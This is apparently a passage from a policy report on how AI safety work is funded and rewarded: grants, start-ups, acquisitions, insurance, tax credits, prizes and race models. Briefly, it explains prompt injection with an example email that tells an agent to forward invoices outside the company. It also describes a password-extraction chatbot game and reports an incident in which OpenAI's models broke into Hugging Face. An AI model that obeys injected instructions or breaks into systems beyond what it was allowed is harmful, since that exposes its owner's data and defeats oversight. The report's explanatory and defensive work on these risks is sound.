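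Start-ups can apply too, but UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. A university can cover its costs in the meantime more easily than a new company can. The fund's future is also unclear. When UK AISI announced the grants, it said the next round would open in the summer, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

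The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund ambitious research, has a larger programme, a £59 million effort to develop tools that can prove mathematically that software or a control system meets its specification (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The early theory grants went mostly to universities, including Edinburgh, Oxford and York (ARIA, *Funded projects*). The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications, two of them led by Oxford.

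In 2026 ARIA put £22 million into eight new cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds defences and £2–3 million for a separate team that attacks them. That is enough to start a company, but it is push funding, like Britain's assurance fund, and ARIA does not promise to buy the result.

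Private donors started earlier. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, an American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had made about $330 million in grants to reduce AI risks by 2023. Longview Philanthropy in Britain had directed over $204 million by June 2026. These totals include work on policy, and much less has gone to technical research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the British fund's launch. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

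The Paris Peace Forum estimates that philanthropies spend roughly $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable. That ratio leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety, so it exaggerates the gap. Depending on a few donors is a more immediate danger for grant recipients. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When the exchange collapsed in 2022, recipients abruptly lost their funding.

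### From first money to first customer

A few investors specialise in safety start-ups. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe AI Fund in 2025, planning to invest about $100,000 at a time. The fund is also a partner of the Alignment Project, which offers researchers private investment for ideas they could sell.

Cybersecurity investors have far more to spend. Jonathan Care, an analyst interviewed in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), cited a count of 62 early-stage investments worth $1.16 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an average of almost $19 million, roughly 30 times the average Alignment Project grant. The count includes companies that have nothing to do with AI, but Care says investors favour AI companies because they expect to sell them at a profit.

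Lakera, a Zurich start-up founded in 2021, found an unusually cheap way to begin when in 2023 it released Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The players' attempts gave Lakera a large collection of real attacks, which it used to improve a product that screens messages sent to AI systems. The file-storage company Dropbox became both a customer and an investor. Lakera raised $20 million in 2024, and the security company Check Point bought it in 2025.

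Dreadnode, which runs simulated attacks on AI agents, raised $14 million in early 2025. Its investors included In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. Less than two years later, the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Dreadnode and another start-up, Fiddler AI. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, says about four-fifths of the reported $495 million price was for Fiddler, which leaves about $100 million for Dreadnode.

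The start-up HASH took public money from ARIA instead. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and looked for places where AI with safety guarantees might help. ARIA says HASH is now working with industrial partners to build and test products, but doesn't report any sales. ARIA has cancelled the follow-up funding call for applications of this kind. It is considering extensions for a few exceptional teams, but the others will have to find customers or investors when their grants end.

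Knack and colleagues found that some of the most capable British defence and security agencies chose to test AI themselves, although the seriousness of their potential mistakes might make them seem natural first customers for safety tools. Security agencies began using AI when few outside companies could test it, and they already had the skills to build up their own testing. They still do most of the work in-house and buy tools only for specialised tasks. Police forces had less expertise, so they hired the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory passed some of the work to a private company. The study is based on only 15 interviews, but it suggests that organisations that adopt AI early may not be among the first to buy other firms' safety tools.

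### What businesses pay for

Companies buy these tools mainly to prevent data leaks, attacks and expensive mistakes. Data leaks are the easiest to explain to a finance director. An employee might paste a customer list into a public chatbot, or a company's own chatbot might repeat confidential documents it can read. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026) describes a product from Bonfy.AI that recognises sensitive data and enforces a company's rules on where it may go, including into AI tools.

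The second problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to summarise the day's emails, and one contains an instruction in white text to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The agent may follow it, because it cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text it was only supposed to read.

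Fiddler sells software that protects AI agents before and after launch. Before launch, developers use it to test an agent for problems such as malicious code or leaks of training data. The software can also try different models and settings to find the least risky combination. Once the agent is in use, Fiddler's own models screen its inputs and outputs. Fiddler says this screening adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request.

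A filter that misses only a few attacks may still be a weak defence against a persistent attacker. If it stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a better than 99% chance of getting through. Making the filter stricter stops more attacks but also blocks more genuine messages. A system that handles a million genuine messages a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand will block 1,000 a day, annoying the customers who sent them.

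This is one reason to limit what an agent can do as well as what it can read. An agent that has no permission to send files outside the company can't leak the invoices, whatever instructions the email contains. Care expects the products that last to be those that determine, while an agent is working, which actions it may take and on whose behalf. He compares them to the systems banks use to approve or refuse a payment. Banks also started with separate tools that each detected part of the problem, and the payments, risk and computing departments could not agree who should pay for them.

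Protection against mistakes is harder to sell on its own, because a wrong answer may look the same as a right one. But buyers can compare the price of a safety tool with the cost of a known failure. If a chatbot handles 100,000 refund requests a year and wrongly grants 1% of them at $50 each, it loses $50,000. A $20,000 tool that halves the error rate would save $25,000 a year, so it is worth buying. This calculation leaves out customers whose valid requests the chatbot refused, unless their complaints cost the company money.

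### Larger companies buy the start-ups

CrowdStrike is one of many security companies buying specialist AI companies. Palmer's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) describes bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of much of the year. Cisco bought Astrix and 1Password bought Apono, both to manage the access that agents and other software have to company systems. The software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In November, The Information's *Palo Alto Networks in Talks to Pay $500 Million for AI Security* reported that Palo Alto was negotiating to buy the three-year-old Clutch Security. The deal would be Palo Alto's fifth acquisition of 2026.

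"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems or using AI to protect other systems, and figures for it often include both. Console, which Palo Alto bought in September, mostly does the second. Its software helps companies find and fix computer problems automatically.

Acquisitions help to start a market by repaying early investors, who can then fund more start-ups, and by letting a small company's tool be sold to the buyer's thousands of existing customers. A hospital that would never have heard of Dreadnode may get its attack tests as part of a product it already uses. CrowdStrike plans to use the test results to recommend improvements to customers' defences.

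They also influence what start-ups build. An investor who hopes to sell a start-up to CrowdStrike will prefer one whose product CrowdStrike's customers want, and those customers mostly want to protect themselves. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) quotes an executive at a technology reseller who is trying to work out which young companies to back, and who worries that many sell a single feature that a larger product will soon include.

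Care thinks AI developers and the companies that manage access to their models will build in detection of prompt injection, which some start-ups sell as a separate product. That would be bad for those start-ups but good for safety, because customers who would never have bought a separate filter would get one anyway. Airbags similarly saved more people once they were standard equipment.

### Do these sales protect anyone else?

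Some of the benefit of AI safety tools goes to people other than the buyer. When a bank prevents a data leak, it protects its customers as well as itself. The bank has a reason to pay for this protection because a leak would bring lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. An agent that resists prompt injection is also less likely to send fraudulent emails to strangers.

Some protections may only move the harm. A visible burglar alarm can send the burglar next door, and a criminal who fails against one company's chatbot can try another's. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars, instead reduced car theft in general where it was available, because thieves could not tell which cars had one. Owners who bought it received less than 10% of the total benefit, which is a reason to expect too few owners to buy it. An AI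 tool might have a similar effect if it leads to arrests or to repairs in a model that many companies use, but a filter that protects one company's chatbot probably won't.

Alongside the acquisitions, CrowdStrike announced another product, the AI Kill Switch, which lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting. In principle, such a switch could protect outsiders from an incident like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the administrator has to decide to use it, and OpenAI's staff did not know about that attack for several days, so they would also have needed a good way to detect it.

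These tools also do little about harm that the buyer intends or profits from. A company whose chatbot encourages lonely customers to spend too much time with it may buy a filter against hackers without changing how the chatbot treats those customers. Researchers have built tools that detect addictive or manipulative behaviour, but companies that profit from such behaviour have the least reason to buy them.

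The sales figures therefore cannot measure how much safer outsiders have become. Fiddler's speed and the more than 100 attack methods Dreadnode uses help buyers compare products, but neither measures harm prevented. A better test would compare the change in incidents affecting third parties before and after companies adopted a tool with the change over the same period at similar companies that had not adopted it. That comparison will be difficult until AI companies have to report such incidents consistently.

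### How insurance could reward safer systems

Insurance could give companies a further reason to buy safety tools. Suppose a company's chatbot has a 4% chance each year of making a mistake that leads to $2 million in legal claims. The expected cost is $80,000 a year, so an insurer might charge $100,000 to cover the claims and its own expenses. The company could spend $20,000 a year testing and repairing the chatbot, which would reduce the risk to 1%. An insurer that trusts the test results could then cut the premium to $25,000, and the company would be $55,000 a year better off.

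If the insurer charges every customer $100,000 whatever their tests show, the company gains almost nothing by testing. It might even be less careful than it would be without insurance, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making customers pay part of each claim and by refusing to cover those who take obvious risks.

Linking premiums to tests also requires evidence that the tests predict claims, which takes time to collect. If an insurer covered 500 chatbots that had passed a test and 500 that hadn't, with true claim rates of 1% and 2% a year, it would expect five claims from the first group and ten from the second in a year. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. The insurer would need several years of data, and by then the companies would be using different models.

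Insurers have begun selling cover for AI systems that perform poorly. Munich Re has done so since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses and legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also started in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

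Other insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. Many older policies did not mention AI, so a company could be covered for an AI failure without paying extra.

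An exclusion can therefore help create a market. A company that loses this accidental cover has to buy a separate policy to stay insured, and the new insurer has a reason to inspect the company's AI. But the company could also go uninsured. If it has little money, people it harms may then receive no compensation, so exclusions alone are a poor safety policy.

Insurers care about harm to outsiders only if their customers would have to pay for it. If an injured person can't prove which chatbot caused the injury, it doesn't affect anyone's premium. Policies also limit how much the insurer pays, so an insurer that covers a developer for up to $10 million has no reason to worry about the difference between a $20 million accident and a $20 billion one.

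AI disasters are also harder to insure because so many customers use the same few models. An insurer can cover thousands of shops against fire because they rarely burn on the same day, but a flaw in one popular model could cause claims from thousands of companies at once.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent. People had similar hopes that insurers would find out which security measures worked and charge careful customers less, but the results were disappointing, at least at first.

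Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied the policies, application forms and pricing rules that insurers filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate. More complex formulas usually started with the size of the customer's business and adjusted the price for other factors. A company's security often affected the price less than its revenue or assets did. Several insurers admitted that they had little data and had based their prices partly on competitors' rates or on other types of insurance.

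Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore's *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020) identified competition as part of the problem. An insurer that asks 200 questions and demands expensive changes may lose the customer to one that asks ten. The same pressure makes auditors lenient. Insurers were more useful after an attack, when they could quickly provide lawyers and technical specialists. A 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

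Insurers raised prices sharply around 2021 after large losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Many insurers also began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The measure is cheap and was easy for insurers to ask about, and companies that wanted cover had a clear reason to adopt it.

It is harder to say how much this reduced successful attacks. Companies with good security find it easier to buy insurance, so a low number of claims among insured companies doesn't prove that insurance made them safer. Prices have since fallen as more insurers entered the market, which makes it easier for customers to refuse insurers' demands.

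The ransomware period suggests that insurers can quickly spread one well-understood precaution once ignoring it has cost them money. They are less likely to discover that precaution themselves. If public researchers found that a particular AI test reliably predicted dangerous failures, insurers could help make it common. A law requiring every insurer to ask for the test would also prevent customers from avoiding it by switching to a less demanding insurer.

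### Build now, or wait until AI is cheaper?

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation, argue for speeding up AI applications that would help people avoid catastrophes, such as tools that improve forecasts, help rivals reach and verify agreements, or detect a new disease. General progress in AI will eventually make many of these tools possible, but they think the order of arrival matters. If AI that can help design a dangerous virus would arrive six months before AI that can detect an outbreak early, bringing the detector forward by six months would close that gap, even though someone would have built it anyway.

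The case for waiting is that AI is getting cheaper very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

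At that rate, a government that would pay $1 million to scan old software today would pay about $77,000 if it waited a year and less than $6,000 if it waited two. Waiting saves the most on the newest abilities, since Epoch finds that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when that score first becomes possible, but only about five-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall decline of five- to ten-fold a year, which would still make waiting attractive.

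But waiting also leaves the software unprotected. If the scan would prevent $2 million of damage during the coming year, it is worth buying at today's price. Waiting makes even less sense for a continuous service such as a fraud filter, because a company that pays for AI screening this year can still get the lower price next year, whereas someone who buys a solar panel early is committed to an expensive panel for decades.

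Most of the cost of a safety product may also come from things other than using AI models. Suppose a product costs $1 million to develop, of which $200,000 pays for using AI models and the rest for staff, trials and sales. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would save only about $185,000. A hospital will still want to see a trial, and Lakera relied on people playing its game to build its collection of attacks. Both take time, and cheaper AI won't speed up every part of them.

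Tests also have to become more demanding, because attackers can use the same cheap models. The Paris Peace Forum reports that in early 2026 the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete by themselves was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost six-fold a year. It adds that models perform better when testers spend more on computing, so a tester with a small budget will underestimate what an attacker could do. The price of passing last year's test may therefore fall sharply with little change in the cost of an adequate test.

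Funders can limit the risk of investing too early by paying for proposals first. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop specialised machine-learning capabilities, and had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. By then, general AI models were improving faster than ARIA had expected, so it cancelled the award and decided to expand the mathematical toolkit instead, so that future models could use it. ARIA lost only a small part of the money when its forecast turned out wrong.

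Early purchases of safety tools are also unlikely to make the underlying AI much cheaper. The solar subsidies probably lowered costs because subsidised customers bought a large share of the world's panels, but safety tools are only a small part of AI use. Early customers can still help a supplier learn which attacks matter, how many false alarms people will tolerate, and how to install the product in an old computer system. Public money is better spent on this learning, and on test data that several suppliers can share, than on large amounts of AI use at today's prices.

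A long contract at a fixed price can overpay a supplier whose costs are falling. Suppose an agency agrees to pay $1 million a year for three years for AI screening, and almost all of that is the cost of running the models. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, the supplier will spend only about $1.1 million and keep most of the $3 million. Germany's solar tariff dealt with falling costs by offering each year's new customers a lower rate. An AI contract could lower the price every few months for the same customer and pay separately for staff and testing, which remain expensive.

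## Tax credits, prizes and subsidies for AI companies

Companies that buy safety tools mostly want to protect themselves, so several researchers and campaigners want governments to pay AI developers for safety work that benefits everyone else. Some would reward spending on safety research, though a developer can report more of it without doing anything new. Others would pay only for a measured result, but a developer can raise its score on many safety tests just by making its model more capable.

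### A tax credit modelled on the one for rare diseases

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on some activity. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose one for AI safety research. They say that for every dollar AI companies spend on safety, tens or even hundreds of dollars go towards more powerful systems.

A precedent for AI safety tax credits is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for diseases so rare that sales would not repay the research. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. Arbel stresses that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed what they spent it on. AI companies can similarly have ample resources but devote few of them to safety. OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing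 power it had secured, but according to Arbel the team received only 1% to 2%.

The Orphan Drug Act gave each successful company seven years without a competing version of its drug, as well as a tax credit, so the number of approvals doesn't show what the credit achieved by itself. The Act is also a weaker precedent because AI safety has no agreed definition and no regulator to judge whether a product meets it. With rare diseases, officials can count patients, and a regulator decides whether each drug works.

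Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a draft of the proposal, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), says qualifying spending would include training staff in secure design, testing models against attackers, and studying how a model reaches its answers. The developer would claim the credit, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would check the claim. The draft suggests that the IRS could build on its experience with ordinary research claims, require detailed documents, and use industry benchmarks. Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to tell real safety work from superficial work.

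*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out a similar credit in more detail. The rate would be 25% for ten years, and eight areas of research would qualify, including fairness and data privacy as well as protection against attacks. A company would have to publish its findings, apart from sensitive details, and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. The publication rule is valuable because it would let other developers use research that taxpayers helped to fund. The group campaigned for Congress to include the credit in its 2025 budget package, as Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported.

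It is unclear how much the credit would be worth. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and gets a $10 million credit, but then describes the $10 million as income on which the developer pays no tax. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, that exemption would save only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the research budget. A true 25% credit would save the full $10 million. A developer that makes a loss would get nothing from either version unless the government paid the credit in cash or let the company sell it, and Haykel mentions both options.

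### Paying for growth, or for new labels

The value of any such credit depends on additionality, meaning how much research happens only because of the credit. Suppose a developer would spend $80 million on safety research this year without a credit and $100 million with a 25% credit. The government gives up $25 million in tax to get $20 million of additional research, so each extra dollar of research costs taxpayers $1.25. The developer's own contribution falls from $80 million to $75 million, and it can spend the difference on making its models more powerful.

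Now suppose the developer hires nobody and still spends $80 million on safety, but reclassifies $20 million of ordinary product testing as safety research. The tax return again shows $100 million and the government again gives up $25 million, but the developer does no extra research.

A government could save money by subsidizing only the increase in spending. In the first case, a 25% credit on the extra $20 million would cost $5 million, and the developer would still get 25 cents for each dollar it added. *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a roughly similar design in the general American research credit, which since 1981 has rewarded companies for spending more than a historical benchmark. But relabelling would still earn the developer $5 million without any real increase in spending.

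The 2025 memo's credit is available only to companies that spend more than they did the year before, but in Haykel's example the 25% applies to the whole budget. A company that spent $100 million last year would get nothing for spending $100 million again, and about $25 million for spending one dollar more. A developer that spent $140 million on an unusual project and then went back to $100 million would lose the credit, so it would do better to raise its budget slightly every year. AI companies are growing so fast that many would probably qualify anyway.

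Some safety research may already qualify for the general R&D tax credit, but the credit also makes it cheaper to develop more powerful AI. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* explains that the credit covers some rented computing power, but not when the company is the main user of the rented computers. OpenAI wants this rule updated, but loosening it would help both safety and capability researchers. A separate safety credit would therefore have to be large enough to shift the balance toward safety research.

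### Rewards for buyers, privileges and medals

Arbel would also give a tax credit to businesses and individuals who use AI systems with a safety certificate. The credit might be 10% of the price of each token, the fragment of text AI companies use as a billing unit. A certifier would check qualities that customers may not pay for on their own, such as resistance to attack, and update the requirements once or twice a year. In the draft Narotzki reviewed, the standards would have come from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

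A tax credit for buyers can influence foreign developers that American regulators can't reach. Arbel gives the example of Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers, which redesigned their products so that American customers could claim energy-efficiency tax breaks. A foreign AI developer that wanted American customers would have the same reason to seek a certificate.

The credit could become expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $14 billion in early 2026, so a 10% credit for its customers would cost the government up to $1.4 billion a year, and most of those customers would have bought its models anyway. The expense might still be justified if the credit led the company to make its models safer. But subsidising use also increases it. If customers use certified systems 10% more and each use is 5% less likely to cause harm, total harm rises by about 4.5%.

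Another of Arbel's ideas, an "AI Safety Charter", would give safer developers priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory paperwork and access to government data for safety research. These privileges would cost the government less than a tax credit. But simpler paperwork makes little sense as a reward for safety if officials rely on that paperwork to discover problems. The Anthropic dispute also showed how a department might use access to contracts as a bargaining tool.

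Arbel also wants a public ranking of developers that solve recognised safety problems, and a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety methods. The medal is modelled on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, created in 1987. That award carries no cash prize, but a study commissioned by NIST estimated that its benefits were about 820 times its costs.

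That figure is weak evidence about AI safety, because most of the benefits came from improvements to the companies' own operations, which they already had a reason to make. Arbel's other example is a federal programme that lets workplaces with good safety practices fly a special flag. Their injury rates are about half their industries' averages, but the programme selects workplaces that already have good records. Medals are cheap enough to try, and they might still influence researchers, who care about their reputations.

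### A European prize for measured safety

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, recommends that the EU publish a series of safety milestones, each with a fixed reward for the first developer whose model reaches it. Other developers could then compete for the next milestone. Companies, universities and other institutions could all take part.

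The idea comes from the way developers raise money for larger models. More data and computing power improve performance fairly predictably, so investors know roughly how much another billion dollars will improve a model. Rehse and colleagues hope milestones will help developers find a similarly predictable way to make models safer. They leave the method open, so a developer could change the training data, the training process or the design of the model.

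Independent teams would try to make each model misbehave, and others would check whether they had succeeded. A milestone might require a certain level of factual accuracy when a user asks for it. Models would also have to perform well in other respects, since a model that refuses to answer anything is safe but useless. The brief suggests measuring this with public contests such as Chatbot Arena, in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. But people may prefer a pleasant answer to a reliable one, and researchers have found that models tuned to sound warm make more mistakes.

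The brief addresses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a test looked for banned words, developers could pass by removing the words and leaving the dangerous advice. Using many testers with different methods should make cheating harder. A board of experts would advise on the tests and the rewards.

The reward has to be just large enough to attract developers, but developers have a reason to exaggerate how much they need. Under a proposal by Rehse and colleagues, a random sample of registered developers would state the smallest reward that would make them compete and the most they would pay for AI chips. Each developer would then have to buy chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. If a developer needed €20 million but asked for €50 million, it would probably be matched with a developer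 that was planning a much bigger project and valued chips more highly, so it would have to overpay for its chips.

This is clever, but it may not work with so few participants. The brief notes that fewer than a handful of companies compete internationally, and that developers might collude to push up the rewards. If exaggeration could add €30 million to a prize, only a very bad deal on chips would discourage it.

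Rehse and colleagues cite the promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine as a successful example of pull funding, but that promise mainly encouraged companies to make more of the vaccines they already had. Their other example, the American military's Grand Challenge for self-driving vehicles, is closer to an AI safety prize because nobody had yet achieved the result. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, and five did in 2005. The judges could easily see which vehicles had finished, whereas a model that passes a safety test may still fail in a situation the testers never tried.

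### When capability looks like safety

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so ordinary capability gains can look like progress on safety. A prize based on such a benchmark could pay developers for improvements they would have made anyway, which is the additionality problem again. The EU's proposed accuracy milestone might have this flaw if more capable models also make fewer factual errors.

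*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. The link between R-Judge results and capability depended on the scoring method. The main score was strongly correlated (0.76) with a test of general knowledge, but the correlation fell to 0.16 when the researchers counted only how often a model correctly cleared harmless records.

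The main score also had a more basic fault, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

A model that looks safe on one test can do badly on another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was the worst at recognizing harmless records as safe on R-Judge, getting only 4% right. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish between a model that refuses a harmful task and one that is too weak to finish it. However, AgentHarm results agreed fairly well with a separate test of whether people could trick models into giving harmful answers, so it does seem to measure something specific.

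*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, across 56 benchmarks, those meant to measure the same capability mostly ranked models in a similar order, while those meant to measure the same kind of safety often didn't, and some gave opposite rankings. The paper doesn't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since something like bias can take many forms. But a tax authority would need to know which form it was paying to reduce. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed test a single exchange with a model, although people often use AI in long conversations or to carry out tasks.

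Arbel accepts that companies may present general AI progress as safety research, and wants outside checks to prevent this. Arbel also argues that AI companies already have all the incentive they need to improve capability, so going to great lengths to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense and could damage their reputations.

This addresses the fear that companies would secretly spend safety money on more powerful models, but a company can also move existing work into a category that earns a larger credit without planning to deceive anyone. Some of that work may be hard to classify. For example, finding out why a model makes coding mistakes could make it both safer and more useful. A company could claim the credit for this research without breaking any rule, even if it would have done the research anyway.

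In a draft paper, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, and narrowing them as measurement improves. They argued that waiting for perfect measures would only favour capability research. That is a fair argument for a small credit now, but not for a large one.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

Even if a subsidy reached the right developer, competitors might respond by taking more risks. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled this problem mathematically in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing power, or compute, at a given price and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

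Two formulas describe what a developer gets for its compute:

performance: p = B · Xₚ^β

safety: s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute a company uses for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the company is, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute helps. The last term, p^(−θ), is included because more powerful systems may be harder to make safe. If θ is large, each gain in performance greatly increases the compute needed to keep the system equally safe. If θ is zero, performance doesn't affect safety. θ could even be negative for a product such as a self-driving car, if customers refuse to buy an unsafe one.

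Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a fixed reward unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the reward and everyone suffers a loss.

When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the world less safe if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its compute for both purposes changes its safety by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), which is 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84. Odds of 9 to 1 against a disaster fall to about 7.6 to 1, so the chance that this developer causes one rises from 10% to nearly 12%. The developer does twice as much safety work, but this isn't enough to offset the increased difficulty of making the system safe. If θ were 0.5, the same doubling would reduce the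 chance of disaster to about 8.5%.

A subsidy that makes compute cheaper for only one developer helps it build a more powerful system, and its rival may respond by moving compute from safety to performance to keep up. If the subsidy is large enough, however, the rival has almost no chance of winning, so the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety without worrying about the race. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100% as one likes.

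The difference comes from the contest formula. When two developers are equal, a 1% improvement in performance raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. When one has a 95% chance of winning, the same improvement adds about 0.05 points, so there is much less to gain by cutting corners.

A modest subsidy can also backfire when it goes to the more careful developer. In one version of the model, the careful developer is the one that fears a disaster more. If it gets cheap compute, its less careful rival may cut back on safety, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for this. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, the careful developer won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Subsidising the less careful developer was the better choice under many of the assumptions tested.

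In another version, the careful developer believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is the better choice when its rival thinks safety is extremely easy. When the two developers disagree only slightly, the better choice depends on the other parameters.

A very large subsidy would give one company something close to a monopoly over a powerful technology, and the government would have to choose the company. The result assumes that developers care only about beating each other. A developer that wants a more powerful system for its own sake will slow down less when its rivals are removed.

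Jensen and colleagues checked their findings by computer for many parameter values but did not prove them mathematically. Developers in the model cannot join or leave the race, and nobody knows the real value of θ. The model is useful mainly as a warning that subsidizing AI companies in general, or even one well-meaning company, might reduce safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model with similar results. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of companies. According to UChicago Harris's (2026) description of the paper, extra resources may improve safety when there are only a few companies, because they can invest in both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then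 supporting those that remain.

### Why a model's supplier may do too little

Tsoy studies more ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, in a market where one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers.

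Accidents cost the businesses money, and safety training reduces that cost:

cost per unit sold = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^h

Here k is the amount of safety data a business collects and n is the amount the provider collects. ρ is less than 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to any one business. The number a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b measures how expensive accidents are, and h measures how quickly they decline as data increases.

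Training by the provider can be very efficient, since it happens once and every business benefits. But the provider has to recover the cost through fees, and it captures only part of the gain when it negotiates them. For example, training that costs $1.2 million might save ten travel agencies $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the provider could collect only half of that in higher fees, it would lose $200,000, so it wouldn't do the training. The agencies could all profit by paying for it together, but each negotiates separately.

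Tsoy's formulas show how large the shortfall can be. If the provider charges a subscription fee and the businesses also do some training, the provider's safety work as a share of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit is:

φ^(1/(1−ρ))

Here φ is the share of the gain that the provider wins in negotiation. If φ and ρ are both one-half, the provider does only a quarter of the best amount. This shortfall would exist even if no third parties were harmed, so it is separate from the externality that motivates most safety subsidies.

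Competition usually leads the businesses to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each can win customers from its rivals by reducing its own costs.

### Subsidies or minimum standards

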